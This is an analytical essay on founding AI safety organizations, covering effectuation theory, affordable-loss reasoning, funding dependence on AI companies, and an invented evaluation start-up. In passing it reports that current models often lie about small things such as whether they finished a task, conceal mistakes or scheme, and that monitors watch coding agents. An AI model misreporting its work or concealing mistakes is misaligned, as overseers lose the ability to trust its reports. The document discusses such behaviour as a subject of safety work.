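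A comment on *There should be more alignment-driven startups* raises a statistical version of the worry, known as regressional Goodhart. The option with the highest score on an imperfect measure usually turns out to be worse than its score suggests, because very high scores are partly luck or error. Suppose a founder picks a project whose appeal to partners is two standard deviations above average. If the correlation between appeal and real value is 0.8, as it might be for lunches, she can expect the project's value to be about 1.6 standard deviations above average. If it is 0.2, she can expect only 0.4, even though her partners will be just as enthusiastic. Both correlations are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real one for AI safety.

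Some people conclude that founders should sell something. *Don't default to nonprofit* points out that revenue gives founders feedback within days, and that a company with paying users must be doing at least one thing well. Such a company can also grow without winning over a small group of trusted grantmakers. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* adds that start-ups can become part of the AI supply chain, where they learn which safety measures would be valuable.

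Revenue from a safety product is evidence of its value when the customer would suffer the harm it is meant to prevent. A business whose coding agent might delete its database has good reason to pay for monitoring, and will notice if the monitoring fails. Revenue is weaker evidence when the harm would fall mostly on other people, as it would if humanity lost control of an AI system. The customer then has less reason to pay for protection, and no quick way to find out whether it works.

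### Will new founders end up working for AI companies?

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong and the workshop where Kidd made his early contacts. He wants more people to start organizations, but he predicted in the same comments that young founders would by default end up selling training environments to large AI companies. These are simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and reward. In his example, a founder might describe an environment that teaches a model to navigate Wikipedia as a way to reduce false statements, but Habryka would regard it as a way to make models more capable. He guessed, without being confident, that such businesses make things worse, and he was fairly confident that they don't make things much better.

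A founder could end up in this business by following the effectual cycle faithfully. She knows machine learning, she talks to people, and the first person to offer her money works for an AI company.

Kidd replied that he knew of only two start-ups of this kind that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka answered that training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years. Habryka's argument is stronger, because a count of existing organizations is weak evidence about how founders will respond to a new incentive.

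Kidd and Habryka also disagree about which organizations count as successes or failures. Kidd said he was particularly excited about the work of Halcyon Futures, an incubator, and named seven organizations it had helped to launch. Habryka was excited about two of them, quite negative about one, and confused or neutral about the rest. One failure in seven is a much higher rate than two in 152, though seven organizations are too few to establish a rate.

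Another commenter defended some training environments. Current models lie so often about small things, such as whether they finished a task, that a monitor can't treat every lie as a warning sign. Training them to lie less would make the remaining lies easier to notice. This commenter thought it more likely than not that ordinary methods, done well, would be enough to make AI systems that could safely help align more powerful ones. Someone who thinks alignment is much harder will see selling these environments as a distraction, so founders need a view about how hard alignment is to tell whether they are drifting from their purpose.

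### Slipping to an easier problem

An organization can drift from its goal without selling anything. A critic of the field's research priorities, whom Kidd calls Jeremy, wrote that it is very hard to get other people to work on the right problem, because they drift to an easier one that doesn't help. He thought this had happened at MATS, which in his view had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment.

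Kidd said Jeremy was referring to two mentors, and that a selection committee including experts in their field had informed a difficult decision. Jeremy conceded he had offered little argument, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered. But he didn't accept deferring to a committee as an excuse. If most of the field has the wrong priorities, as he believes, a committee drawn from it will probably share them.

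Habryka also thought that the quality of participants had fallen over several rounds and that half of them could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd denied this. He reported that MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all improved. Someone who had attended both an early round and a recent one said that most recent participants were very concerned about the risk, but a few seemed hardly to have thought about it.

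Habryka suspected that mentors' ratings of MATS participants had risen because more of the mentors now wanted only skill in machine learning. Kidd said this was basically correct but, unlike Habryka, considered it a strength. MATS depends on its mentors as partners, and they also rate its participants. If mentors come to want something different, MATS can change to suit them and its ratings will keep going up. An organization in this position needs at least one measure of success that its partners don't supply.

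Job placements have the same weakness. A commenter who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020 recalled that the participant they had most obviously influenced had seemed uninterested in AI safety, decided by the end to work on it, and a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimated that only about 2 percent of MATS alumni work on making models more capable at leading AI companies, while 22 percent work on safety at for-profit companies. Readers who think that safety teams mainly make those companies look responsible will find the second figure more worrying than the first.

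### Can experience replace the missing signal?

Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how models work internally, thinks founding an AI safety organization well usually requires experience in the field, because founders constantly have to judge what would be best, have no mentor to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He is happy for people without this experience to start organizations with a co-founder who has it, but he struggled to think of a successful organization that lacked such a person.

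Kidd replied that people learn founding best by doing it. Nanda had written relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when Kidd first asked him to be a MATS mentor, but he became one of the field's most influential mentors. Kidd accepted that strong researchers should lead research start-ups, but thought people could learn on the job in advocacy, training programs or product development. He also said that a healthy field would have many small start-ups, even if most were doomed.

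This doesn't easily answer Nanda's point about feedback. A mentor can see within months whether his students are producing good research, but someone who founds an organization to prevent a catastrophe may work for years without learning that her approach is useless. Sarasvathy and Botha also write that beginners may quickly learn to start from their means and use surprises, but usually need a lot of practice to master the crazy-quilt principle. An inexperienced AI safety founder is therefore likely to be worst at choosing partners, and her partners' money is already a poor guide.

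One of Kidd's arguments for recruiting outsiders is that most smart people don't work on AI safety, so bringing them in is critical to finding new lines of research. Another commenter objected that incubators, pitches and funders' calls for proposals push newcomers toward what the field already values. If everyone has overlooked a problem, a founder won't discover it by asking them. Kidd answered that criticism of pitches can reveal blind spots and that many funders and founders keep lists of things they want built. He also saw nothing wrong with starting another evaluation company, since only three or four of a decent size existed.

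Funders' lists contain only gaps that somebody has already noticed. The crazy-quilt principle works against an outsider who sees a new gap, because people rarely commit resources to a problem they don't believe in. She may have to act more like Howard Schultz, who kept asking for money after most investors had turned him down.

### An evaluation start-up and its first partner

Suppose a founder has built a test of whether AI agents conceal their mistakes. She wants to warn the public about models that do, and she has $100,000 a year from small donors. Her first committed partner is a leading AI company.

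| The company's commitment | Her product | Her access | Her independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | A slow, thorough test with public results | Public models | She publishes whatever she likes |
| Two weeks with an unreleased model | A faster test that fits the release schedule | One unreleased model | The company checks her report for secrets |
| $400,000 a year for regular tests | A test of the mistakes its customers complain about | All its new models | 80 percent of her income comes from the company |
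| Another $600,000 a year for training tasks | Tasks that teach models to admit mistakes | Part of the training process | 91 percent of her income comes from the company |

Borrowing a model is valuable because she can find problems before the public is exposed to them. In return, she signs a confidentiality agreement and drops the slowest part of her test. The contract lets her hire three engineers. The company's customers mostly complain about agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't, so the engineers work on that, and nobody has time for rarer and more dangerous kinds of concealment. Then the company asks for training tasks based on the test. These tasks may make its models more honest, but once a model has practiced on tasks similar to the test, a good score is weaker evidence that it is honest elsewhere.

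Each of these deals might be reasonable, and each adds to her means. But suppose she finds that the company's next model conceals mistakes more often than the last one. Before the deals, she would have published the result that week. She now needs permission to describe an unreleased model, and three engineers could lose their jobs if the company cancels its contracts. She may still insist on publishing, but she has made it much harder for herself.

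A different first partner would have shaped her goal differently. If a state regulator had committed first, she might have kept the slow test and turned it into a published standard, but she would probably have had to wait longer to see an unreleased model.

Dependence can develop even without payment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could remove private details from the public version. METR noted a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

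METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with the companies affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It contested removals only when they met a fairly high bar, left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises is a reason to trust it. But the public might have found a comparison useful. A newer organization with fewer donors would also have less power to refuse such terms.

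Access to unreleased models also restricts what evaluators can tell their own colleagues. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company's secrets, but it means fewer people can question the researchers' conclusions.

Apollo Research's history is the closest real parallel to the example. It started in 2023 with a plan to detect deception. It reports that it tested OpenAI's o1 before release and ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. That year it also worked with OpenAI on ways to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. In 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a commercial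 product, Watcher, that monitors coding agents. In November, it announced a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months examining OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use of AI.

These changes fit Apollo's original purpose well. It argues that outsiders need the same access as employees because tests of a finished model can miss problems that arose much earlier in development. Watcher may make Apollo less dependent on AI companies if enough other businesses buy it. Nothing in this history shows that Apollo has softened a finding to please a partner. But evaluators who can work only from inside a company have a lot to lose if that company stops inviting them.

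### Safeguards in use

The simplest protection is to refuse some of the money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from employees of the leading ones. In an earlier appeal for donations, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from such employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR still uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies, and Barnes listed this among its conflicting incentives.

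Refusing this money makes it harder for METR to compete with AI companies for staff. METR can afford to refuse it because many foundations and individuals donate. A founder without such donors could instead limit each company to a quarter of her organization's income. She would then need $1.2 million from other sources before taking the full $400,000 contract. That would slow her down, but she would find out early whether anybody else valued the work.

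Avoiding AI companies' money can leave an organization dependent on one large donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. A large general grant gives researchers more freedom than several small grants for specific purposes, because they can disagree with the funder for several years before they need more money. They will still have to ask eventually, and few other funders could replace a grant of that size.

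Founders can also agree on rules before anyone knows the results. Sarasvathy and Botha recommend "umbrella agreements," in which partners settle how they will make later decisions. METR did something similar in its 2026 project. Some of its earlier arrangements had given companies the right to approve its evaluation reports, but the new agreements gave them no such right over the industry-wide report. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections. The founder in the example would do best to ask for such terms when the company first offers to lend her a model, because she has no contract to lose yet.

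A company's charter can protect its mission from investors. According to Luthien, an AI safety organization that is also becoming a public benefit corporation, Apollo reserved two board seats for independent directors who look after its mission. Apollo also hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property and paid the nonprofit a fair price for it. Apollo Research (2026) said it had always told the foundations funding it that it might become a public benefit corporation, and that it would spend the nonprofit's remaining money on the nonprofit's mission.

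Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a director who guards the mission, but the company has put off the appointment and set no deadline. For now, the mission is protected mainly by the founders, who have signed pledges and hold shares with seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders can outvote everyone else as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This would stop an investor from changing Luthien's purpose against their will, but the founders could still change it themselves after a few years of listening to customers.

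Disclosure is easier than any of these measures. MATS's *Financial Transparency* publishes its bylaws, its conflict-of-interest policy and its donations, including access to OpenAI's products worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026. This lets critics like Habryka check where MATS's support comes from, though it doesn't make MATS less dependent on its donors.

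## Is affordable loss a sound rule when failure can harm others?

A founder who follows the affordable loss principle limits what she could lose, so she doesn't have to estimate her chances of success. This works well for a chef who pays for her own ingredients. But a limit on the founder's own losses doesn't limit what other people could lose. The founder of an AI safety organization usually spends other people's money and hires researchers whom other organizations want, and she might make AI more dangerous by mistake.

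### Affordable loss and expected value

Suppose a venture has probability p of success and brings a gain s if it succeeds and a loss f, written as a negative number, if it fails. Its expected value is ps + (1 − p)f. Someone who follows expected value goes ahead when that sum is above zero, or when p is greater than −f/(s − f). Messinese uses this threshold in the model behind his Italian trial.

A founder who follows affordable loss sets a limit L, the most she is able and willing to lose, and goes ahead if the loss is no bigger than L, whatever p and s are.

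The table applies both rules to a venture that would gain 100 or lose 10, in thousands of dollars. The threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09.

| Chance of success | Founder's limit | Expected value | Expected value rule | Affordable loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | −4.5 | Stop | Go |
| 0.3 | 10 | 23 | Go | Go |
| 0.5 | 5 | 45 | Go | Stop |

At a 5 percent chance of success, affordable loss lets the founder take a bet that loses $4,500 on average. The bet may still be reasonable if the project is worth doing even when it fails. For example, a founder who would pay $5,000 for the experience alone still gains slightly on average.

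With a 50 percent chance of winning, she would turn down an excellent bet under the affordable loss rule. If losing $10,000 would mean losing her home, she is right not to take the bet alone. But she could find a partner to put up half the money for a share of the gain, which would bring her possible loss within her limit.

In Messinese's model, by contrast, founders who use affordable loss still weigh the odds, but they count only the loss they have decided they can afford, which he assumes is smaller than the full cost of developing the idea. A founder who counts a loss of 5 instead of 10 needs only about a 5 percent chance of success instead of 9 percent. This would explain why she takes on long shots, but it assumes that she can halve the investment without reducing the gain. A chef might manage that by borrowing a kitchen, but a founder who needs to buy a $10,000 machine can't spend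 only $5,000.

### When nobody knows the odds

The main defense of the rule is *Affordable Loss* (Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues, 2009). It accepts that the rule can lead people to start ventures with a negative expected value, but argues that founders creating something new often have no believable figures for the gain or the chance of success, while they can know what they would lose.

Their example is 1-800-AUTOPSY, a company that provides autopsies on demand. When Vidal Herrera started it in 1988, he could work out what he was putting in but had no sales history from which to estimate demand. Anyone who compared his idea with a more predictable business would have dropped it.

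An unknown gain is a serious problem for the expected value rule, because it makes the threshold unknown too. If the loss is 10 and the gain could be anywhere from 20 to 1,000, the minimum chance of success the founder needs is between 1 and 33 percent. Even if she knew her chance was exactly 10 percent, she couldn't tell whether to go ahead. The defense is weaker when she has a rough idea of the gain. In the example from the table, she only needs to know whether p is better than one in eleven.

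Affordable loss can also change the venture itself. Dew and colleagues imagine an employee who has $250,000 and needs $2 million for a venture. He could ask whether he can bear to lose the $250,000 and two years, and then design a venture he can start with that money and time, instead of trying to raise the other $1.75 million before he leaves his job. Dew and colleagues also conjecture that ignoring forecasts of gains might even improve decisions when the forecasts are mostly noise.

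Real options reasoning also limits losses, by treating an investment as a series of stages that a company can abandon. Suppose the founder with a 5 percent chance of success can first spend $2,000 on a trial that reveals whether the venture will work, and spend the other $8,000 only if it will. Most of the time she loses $2,000 instead of $10,000, and the expected value rises from −$4,500 to $3,100.

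An effectual founder might also spend in stages, since Dew and colleagues tell founders to keep cutting their cash costs toward zero. But she wouldn't calculate what each stage is worth, because that requires estimates of the gain and the odds. *The Affordable Loss Principle* (Sarasvathy, 2006) also objects that real options analysis treats the possible outcomes as fixed in advance, although a founder and her partners may be able to change them. This objection is fair for a venture that is still taking shape, but weaker for one that needs an expensive machine to do one particular job.

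### Harm to people outside the venture

So far, only the founder and her partners could lose anything. Now suppose that a venture has a 30 percent chance of success, which gives it an expected value of 23, but also has a 1 percent chance of causing a harm of 5,000 to other people. That risk lowers the expected value by 50, to −27. To break even, the venture would need about a 55 percent chance of success, instead of 9 percent without the risk to others. But the founder still can't lose more than 10, so she would go ahead under the affordable loss rule.

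A founder who calculated expected value only for herself would also ignore harm to others. She could correct this by adding that harm to her calculation, but she couldn't do the same with affordable loss, which covers only the founder's own losses.

For an AI safety founder, the harm might come from a flawed test. A developer inclined to delay a model might run the founder's deception test, get a clean result and release the model. If the test missed the deception, the public would have been safer without the test. The damage is unrelated to what the founder loses if her organization closes.

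Bringing in partners doesn't solve this. Dew and colleagues describe each partner deciding separately what they can afford to lose, which protects everyone who commits something. Members of the public have committed nothing, so nobody asks them what they can afford to lose.

Sarasvathy argues that conventional analysis ignores the cost of not starting a venture, which may be "arbitrarily high" when nobody can predict what the venture would have become. This seems especially relevant to AI safety, since a test that nobody builds might have prevented a disaster. But a bad test might also help cause a disaster, and that harm may be arbitrarily large too. If we can't know how much is at stake either way, the stakes don't favor starting a venture over not starting one.

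The rule also leaves out most of the good that an AI safety organization could do. A researcher with $5,000 in savings might turn down a project that would be worth millions to the public. A grant that pays her salary can fix this. But once a funder covers her costs, she has little of her own at stake, so the rule will seldom stop her from doing anything.

### Should AI safety founders be risk-averse?

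A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that the usual reason for backing founders who take risks doesn't hold in AI safety, where the possible harm is as unlimited as the possible benefit. Investors in ordinary start-ups like such founders because an investor can't lose more than she puts in, while her gains have no ceiling. If she backs enough unrelated companies, a few large successes can pay for the failures.

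Suppose a project is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. An investor who would collect the whole gain but could lose only a stake of 10 would make 45 on average, even though the average for everyone taken together is zero.

This is a good reason not to copy investors' taste for risk, but it doesn't quite show that founders should be risk-averse. A risk-averse person turns down some bets that are favorable on average. The venture with an expected value of −27 loses on average, so even someone indifferent to risk should refuse it. Extra caution makes more sense when the harm would be irreversible, because later gains couldn't repair it.

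The commenter also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When several people could each take the same action alone, the person who overrates it most is the most likely to act. If ten founders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will start it. The affordable loss rule does little to prevent this, because a founder who can bear her own loss can start without anyone else's agreement.

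A founder can protect herself by taking refusals more seriously when other people would bear the harm. Howard Schultz kept going after most investors turned him down, but if they had been right, he and his backers would have borne most of the loss. An AI safety founder would have a much stronger reason to stop than he did if most of the well-informed people she consulted told her that her project was dangerous.

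Ryan Kidd, who wrote the post, replied that most AI safety start-ups have less potential for harm than the commenter supposed. He argued that so many companies are working to make AI more capable that a small organization would find it hard to make things significantly worse, let alone by enough to outweigh its expected benefits. He made exceptions for a new AI developer the size of the French company Mistral and for a toxic advocacy organization. He also wondered whether Mechanize and Calaveras, which sell training environments, might be exceptions.

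In the example with a 30 percent chance of success, the venture breaks even when the chance of serious harm is 0.46 percent. Kidd's view is, in effect, that most AI safety start-ups are well below their own break-even point. He may well be right about the harm of slightly speeding up AI, because one small company adds little to what the industry is already doing. His argument applies less well to false reassurance. If only a few outsiders test a model, one mistaken result could affect its release, however many other companies are building models.

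Training and recruitment programs can also do harm that their organizers never see. The commenter who had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with its recruitment workshops described such projects as "low-information, high-leverage bets." An organizer might talk to someone for a few hours and change what that person does for years, without knowing them well enough to predict how. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. That guess is compatible with Kidd's optimism about most projects, but the commenter's account also suggests that one can tell little about the size of the risk from a founder's good intentions.

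### Can a founder just try again?

Sarasvathy defends small failures on the grounds that a founder who loses little each time can try again. How much this helps depends on how many attempts the founder has time for.

If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table also shows what happens if a founder shortens her attempts.

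| Attempts | Length of each | Total time | Chance of success each time | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 months | 15 years | 10% | 65% |
| 2 | 18 months | 3 years | 10% | 19% |
| 6 | 6 months | 3 years | 10% | 47% |
| 6 | 6 months | 3 years | 3% | 17% |

A chef probably has time to spend 15 years finding a business that works. An AI safety founder doesn't know whether she has 15 years or three before her work would come too late. If she has three, Sarasvathy's defense is much weaker in her case.

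Shorter attempts, such as the six-month trials that Marius Hobbhahn recommended, would help if they didn't reduce the chance of success too much. Six short attempts are better than two long ones if each short attempt has at least about a 3.5 percent chance of success. That seems achievable for a training course, because running it once can show whether anyone learns anything. It seems less likely for research that needs a year to produce a result.

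Dew and colleagues similarly suggest that a founder risk perhaps half of the money she can afford to lose, so that she can try a second project if the first one fails. If each project has a 10 percent chance of success, this raises her overall chance from 10 to 19 percent. But if halving the money also halves each project's chance to 5 percent, two attempts give her slightly less than 10 percent, which is no better than putting all the money into one.

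These figures also depend on the assumption that a failure is no evidence about the next attempt. Suppose instead that half of all founders have a 20 percent chance of success on every attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 10 percent, but the chance that a randomly chosen founder succeeds at least once in ten attempts falls from 65 to 45 percent. After five failures, the odds are about three to one that a founder is in the half with no chance.

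*A Market for Lemons* (2017), a study of serial entrepreneurs, suggests that there is adverse selection among them, meaning that the people who choose to try again may not be the ones with the best prospects. It also raises doubts about how much they learn from experience. If founders did learn, trying again would help more than the table implies. For example, a founder whose chance of success rose from 10 to 15 percent after her first failure would have a 23.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. But learning requires feedback, and an AI safety founder may never find out whether her last project made anyone safer.

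Each new attempt also adds to the risk for other people. If each of ten ventures has a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm, there is almost a 10 percent chance that at least one of them will. A successful restaurant chain can make up for its owner's nine failed cafés, but a successful AI safety project may not be able to undo the harm done by the founder's earlier ones.

A funder can shorten the wait by backing ten founders at once. If their chances are independent, the field gets its 65 percent chance within 18 months. Kidd similarly wrote that a "hits-based approach" would be ideal if the field is short of good ideas. This argument applies better to a funder with a large budget than to any one founder, and acting on it takes ten teams' worth of money and people at the same time.

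### Whose losses count?

Suppose a founder puts $20,000 of her savings into an evaluation start-up, receives a $900,000 grant, and hires three researchers. The organization closes after 18 months.

| Loss | Who bears it | Does the founder's own limit cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 and 18 months of her time | The founder | Yes |
| $900,000 | The funder, and whoever would have received the money instead | No, though the funder can set its own limit |
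| Four and a half years of researchers' work | The researchers, and the projects they would have joined | No |
| False confidence in a model that she tested | The public | No |

How much the field loses in researchers' time depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done. If Hobbhahn was right that many capable people couldn't find a place in AI safety, the field may have lost very little, and the organization's staff will have gained some experience. If they left a team that was finding serious flaws in new models, their absence may be the largest loss in the table. Similarly, a funder with more money than good applicants gives up less by making the grant than one that has to turn down a promising project.

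Founders may also underestimate these losses for psychological reasons. Drawing on behavioral economics, Dew and colleagues propose that people risk a windfall more freely than the same sum in savings. Their example is Fred Smith, who started FedEx with $2 million from his own inheritance and $2 million from his sister's. They also expect founders to accept losing time more readily than losing money, because the value of time is more ambiguous. They present both ideas as propositions to test.

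If this is right, AI safety founders are especially likely to set their affordable loss too high. A grant is much like a windfall, and much of what they put into their work is time, which may be the field's scarcest resource. A founder could correct for this by asking whether she would still go ahead if the grant were her own savings. Before making a job offer, she could also ask where the candidate would otherwise work.

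### Closing an organization in time

Affordable loss does have a useful safeguard against wasting other people's resources. Investors often put more money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. According to Dew and colleagues, a founder who decides she can lose $200,000 and two years also commits to quitting, or at least seriously considering it, once she has used them up. They speculate that this makes her less likely to keep putting money into a failing project.

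Dew and colleagues' main example doesn't fit the affordable-loss rule very well. Tom Fatjo, an accountant in Houston, borrowed $7,000 for a garbage truck in 1970 and collected his neighbors' garbage before work for more than a year. He then left his job and built Browning Ferris, a billion-dollar waste company. Starting part-time with one truck limited what he could lose. But Fatjo recalled that on his worst night he remembered having committed himself to succeed "whatever it takes," which is the opposite of a limit. Dew and colleagues recognize that such intensity can lead to financial ruin, and they recommend setting a limit beforehand to restrain it.

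Even a founder who keeps to her limit may stop at the wrong time. Sarasvathy writes that the effectual process stops when the entrepreneur runs out of affordable loss, when nobody else commits anything, or both. Neither condition depends on whether the work does any good. A company without customers eventually runs out of cash, but a nonprofit with loyal donors can survive for years without achieving much. If the founder draws a salary, she may never reach her limit. In the Italian trial, founders who learned effectuation were, if anything, slower to quit.

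A loss limit can also lead a founder to close a good project too soon. Messinese notes that it could stop a founder even when the news is encouraging. Dew and colleagues expect founders who use affordable loss to invest too little in almost every venture that survives, and to miss some large opportunities as a result. If an AI safety team gets six months of funding and its researchers leave before they finish their first test, the founder has lost little money but also learned little about the idea.

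She therefore needs a rule for stopping that depends on results as well as resources. The charity Evidence Action closed its No Lean Season program when the program fell below a standard for success that the staff already understood and knew how they were measuring. It may have helped that the program belonged to a larger organization that continued without it.

An AI safety founder could decide at the start to close if no developer had changed a decision because of her test within 18 months. She could also decide to withdraw the test at once if developers used it to support claims it couldn't justify. The first condition limits wasted effort, and the second limits harm, which can occur while the organization still has plenty of money. Telling her funders about both conditions would make it harder for her to drop either one quietly.

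Funders can make closing less painful by setting aside a few months' pay for the staff and helping them find other work. AI safety has few large funders, so they could do this more easily than thousands of separate investors. They could also ask the founder to publish what went wrong, so that the next team doesn't spend another 18 months learning the same thing.

### A version of the rule that includes other people

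A founder could keep affordable loss for the people who choose to take part, and add a separate test for everyone else. She would go ahead only if both of these conditions held:

1. She and each of her partners could afford to lose what they put in.
2. The expected gain was greater than the expected losses to everyone, including people outside the venture.

For the second condition, let q be the chance of harming outsiders and H the size of that harm. The founder goes ahead only if ps + (1 − p)f − qH is above zero, where f now includes the grant money and what the staff could have achieved elsewhere.

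Suppose that including these costs raises the loss from 10 to 30. With a gain of 100 and a 30 percent chance of success, the venture is worth 9 before she considers harm to outsiders. If the harm would be 5,000, she should go ahead only if its probability is below 0.18 percent. The venture is worth 4 if the probability is 0.1 percent and −41 if it is 1 percent, but she has no reliable way to tell these probabilities apart.

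The founder cannot ignore q and just set a limit on H, as she does for her own losses. For almost any AI safety project, someone can tell a story in which it contributes to a catastrophe, and another in which abandoning it does. A strict limit on the worst conceivable harm would therefore rule out both starting the project and dropping it. To choose between them, she needs at least a rough idea of which story is more likely, so the new rule brings back some of the prediction that affordable loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

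She can rely less on prediction by reducing the possible harm. She could try her test only on models that the developer has already decided not to release, state in every report what the test can't detect, and forbid the developer to cite the test as proof of safety. If these precautions reduced the possible harm from 5,000 to 500, she would need to know only that its probability was below 1.8 percent. Reducing the harm to 50 would raise that limit to 18 percent.

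## Which decisions call for forecasts, and which do not?

Sarasvathy separates effectual and causal logic sharply in theory so that people can mix them in practice. In *Reimagining Entrepreneurship Education Through New Frontiers of Effectuation*, Hendrick reports her telling a meeting of teachers that using one technique doesn't rule out another. But a founder who accepts this still needs to know when to use each logic, and researchers disagree about whether that depends on the age of her organization, its circumstances or the particular decision.

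### Does it depend on the organization's age?

According to Perry and colleagues' summary of Sarasvathy's 2001 article, founders emphasize effectual logic early on and move to causal strategies as the firm and its market become more predictable. In *Knowing What to Do and Doing What You Know*, Read and Sarasvathy (2005) proposed, for researchers to test, that successful firms are more likely to have started effectually and grown causally. They also proposed that few expert entrepreneurs manage the transition to running a large corporation, so a founder may have to leave once her effectual approach has made the firm large.

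On this account, a new AI safety organization should start with whatever its founders have, then settle into fixed products and targets, perhaps under a new chief executive. But this assumes its surroundings become more predictable as it gets older. An organization that tests AI models may know its funders well after three years and still have little idea how the next models will behave.

Reymen, Andries and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Dynamics of Strategic Decision Making in Venture Creation*, traced 385 decisions in nine technology ventures from the region where the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany meet. They used 56 interviews and 494 documents, and checked each decision for four signs of effectual logic and four of causal logic. A decision could show both. For example, a solar company they call SunCo looked for a technology that would use its knowledge of glass and coatings (effectual)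 and set it apart from competitors (causal).

In eight of the nine ventures, effectual logic dominated before the founders decided to start a company. Causal logic became more common later, as Sarasvathy had predicted, but six ventures also shifted back toward effectual logic. Reymen and colleagues found 17 large shifts in all. Founders usually became more effectual after deciding to consider more technologies, products or markets, and more causal after narrowing their focus. They tended to widen their options when uncertainty grew or money ran short, and to narrow them when uncertainty fell or investors pressed them to focus.

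A company that bred new varieties of apple went back and forth in this way. In 1997 one founder used a family contact to try selling directly through a supermarket chain, and sales of his own varieties rose by 300 percent. The founders then chose 20 varieties to commercialize and looked for investors. By 2001 they had no substantial revenue, and the investors they most wanted disliked genetic modification. They became open to traditional breeding and wrote a new plan with a chief executive from their own network. In 2005 they narrowed the business again, to fruit quality, and by 2010 they were missing their sales targets.

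If AI safety organizations behave like these ventures, their founders will switch several times, for instance after a funder turns them down or a new one attaches conditions. The study is good evidence that ventures switch more than once, but weaker evidence about why. Looking for new uses for one's technology is close to the definition of effectual reasoning, so part of the link between wider options and effectual logic is true by definition. The researchers also didn't measure whether switching helped.

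Faulty memory probably doesn't explain why founders effectuated early on, since people tend to remember their decisions as more planned than they were. But founders have few people to hire and little to patent before their company exists, so they have fewer occasions to plan.

The type of work may matter more than the start-up's stage. *The entrepreneurial logic of startup software development* (Nguyen-Duc, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2021) studied 40 software start-ups and found that prototyping tended to go with effectual logic and software testing with causal logic. Effectual events averaged 74 percent of all events in the youngest start-ups, 75 percent in the middle group and 51 percent in the most mature group, but that last group had only four start-ups and the difference was not significant.

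These percentages probably overstate how effectual the start-ups were. The researchers counted following personal preferences as effectual, and this was the most common effectual item, with 71 of 450 entries. But a founder who builds what she likes may be making a bold forecast that other people will like it too.

### Does it depend on the decision?

Humphrey, Leiblein and Ross (2024) argue in *A Contingent Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* that a founder should choose her method according to how well she can quantify the possible outcomes. Her ability to quantify them is a matter of degree and depends on her experience as well as the situation. Novel decisions are usually uncertain because nobody has data on them, but a routine decision can be uncertain too. A company may have a standard procedure for hiring a chief executive and still have little idea how the new one will perform.

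| Uncertainty | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Forecast future cash flows and discount them | A retail chain opens another branch |
| Moderate | Compare the project with similar firms | An investor values a company by its competitors' prices |
| High | Take a small step that leaves room to expand or withdraw | Zara opens one flagship store in a new country |
| Very high | Use simple rules, and trial and error | Netflix's founders mail DVDs to see whether they arrive intact |

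Experiments can make the outcome of a decision more predictable. Once Netflix's founders knew how quickly the discs arrived and in what condition, they could have used that information in a more formal calculation.

If this account is right, a new AI safety organization will calculate for some decisions and experiment for others in the same week, and an experienced founder will calculate where a beginner has to experiment. The paper has no data of its own, but its account fits a finding by Chandler and colleagues that founders facing more uncertainty tended to plan less and experiment more.

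A founder first has to judge how uncertain her situation is, and Sarasvathy warns that novices may misjudge this. It is easier to ask whether believable forecasts would lead her to different choices. If they all lead to the same choice, she can stop forecasting. If they lead to different choices and she can't tell which forecast is right, she needs a step small enough that she can accept the loss if she is wrong.

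### An invented first year: what to build

In this invented example, two engineers, Ruth and Daniel, have quit their jobs with $90,000 in savings, enough to live on for nine months at $10,000 a month. They can build tests for AI agents, and they want to reduce the risk that agents cause serious harm by exceeding their permissions, for example by opening accounts that a user has put off limits.

If they were purely effectual, they would adapt scripts they already know how to write and have a rough test running in two weeks. They would then show it to Priya, a former colleague whose company uses coding agents. If they were purely causal, they would list the ways an agent could cause a catastrophe and estimate how likely each one is and how many people are working on it. They would then choose the test with the greatest expected benefit, even if neither of them could build it yet.

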